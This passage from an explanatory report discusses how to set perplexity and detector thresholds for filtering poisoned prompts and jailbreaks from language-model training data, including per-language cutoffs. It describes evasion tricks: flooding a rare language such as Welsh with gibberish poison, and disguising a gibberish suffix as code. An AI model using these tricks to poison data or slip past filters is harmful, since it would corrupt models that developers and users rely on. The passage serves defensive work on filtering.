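No threshold meets both conditions. The company could hire about 25 times as many reviewers, accept more poison or use two thresholds. With two thresholds, it could send the highest-scoring 0.2% of prompts to reviewers and ignore the ratings on the next 4.8%. About 750 of the poisoned prompts would then go to reviewers, 210 would lose their ratings and 40 would get through unchanged. That would meet the target if the reviewers recognise the poison and the attack depends on ratings.

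Measurements can show where a stricter filter stops being worthwhile. In one set of tests by Shi and colleagues, a perplexity filter with 20-token windows caught 81% of gibberish attacks with no false alarms, and 90.5% at false positive rates of both 0.5% and 1%. If those rates held for the pool of 10 million prompts, raising the false positive rate from zero to 0.5% would catch about 24 more of the 250 poisoned prompts and flag 50,000 more clean ones. Raising it to 1% would flag another 50,000 clean prompts and catch no more poisoned ones. The measured rate of zero is also uncertain, because a filter with no false alarms on 1,000 test emails could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.3%, or 30,000 prompts in this pool.

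Developers sometimes choose the threshold that gives the best F2 score, as Alon and Kamfonas did. This score depends on how common attacks are in the test data. A filter with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% has an F2 of 83% if one prompt in a hundred is an attack, but only 1.2% in the pool with 250 poisoned prompts in 10 million. A threshold that maximises F2 on a typical test set will therefore be too low for a real pool, unless the developer recalculates precision for the lower rate of poisoned prompts.

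### Separate thresholds for languages and content types

A threshold that suits one kind of text can be wrong for another, as Wu and colleagues found with tweets and exam questions. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) used perplexity to discard badly scanned documents. The developers had to set the cut-off by hand for each collection, choosing 2,310 for old American newspapers and 1,500 for European Union documents.

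Liu's tests show the same problem with trained detectors. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the database records in a customer-service test. A company that calibrated it on web pages would not have seen how often it flags structured data, which users also paste into chats.

A threshold shared across languages can also miss attacks. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) reports that keeping false positives at about 1% required a threshold of 0.78 in English, but only 0.72 to 0.74 in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Using the English threshold for the other languages would let more attacks through. Even with separate thresholds, the detector caught only 5% to 9% of jailbreaks.

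*FineWeb2* (2025), which filters web text in many languages, compares several ways to set a threshold for each language. One method removes the same share of text as in English. Another keeps the ratio between the threshold and the median constant. If the English threshold is 884 and the median is 126, as in Zhu and colleagues' test, the ratio is about 7, so a language with a median of 300 would get a threshold of about 2,100. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that removing a fixed percentage in each language worked better than using one fixed score. Both projects aimed to improve the quality of pretraining data, not to find poison.

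Dropping the same percentage of prompts in every language spreads the false alarms evenly, but an attacker can exploit this in a language with few prompts. If the pool contains 2,000 Welsh prompts and the filter drops the worst 1%, it drops 20. If an attacker adds 250 gibberish prompts in Welsh, the filter drops only 22 or 23, so more than 220 of them get through. The company should therefore set each language's cutoff score on older or trusted text and apply it to the new pool. For rare languages, it may have too little trusted text to do this reliably, and human review would be safer than automatic deletion.

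Sorting prompts into groups also introduces mistakes. *AboutMe* found that language-identification tools sometimes fail to recognise English text that names products, people or places from outside the main English-speaking countries. One tool was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Code would need an especially high perplexity threshold, so an attacker could put brackets and semicolons around a gibberish suffix to make the whole prompt count as code. Giving each passage its own threshold, instead of one for the whole prompt, would make this trick harder, but short passages are harder to classify.
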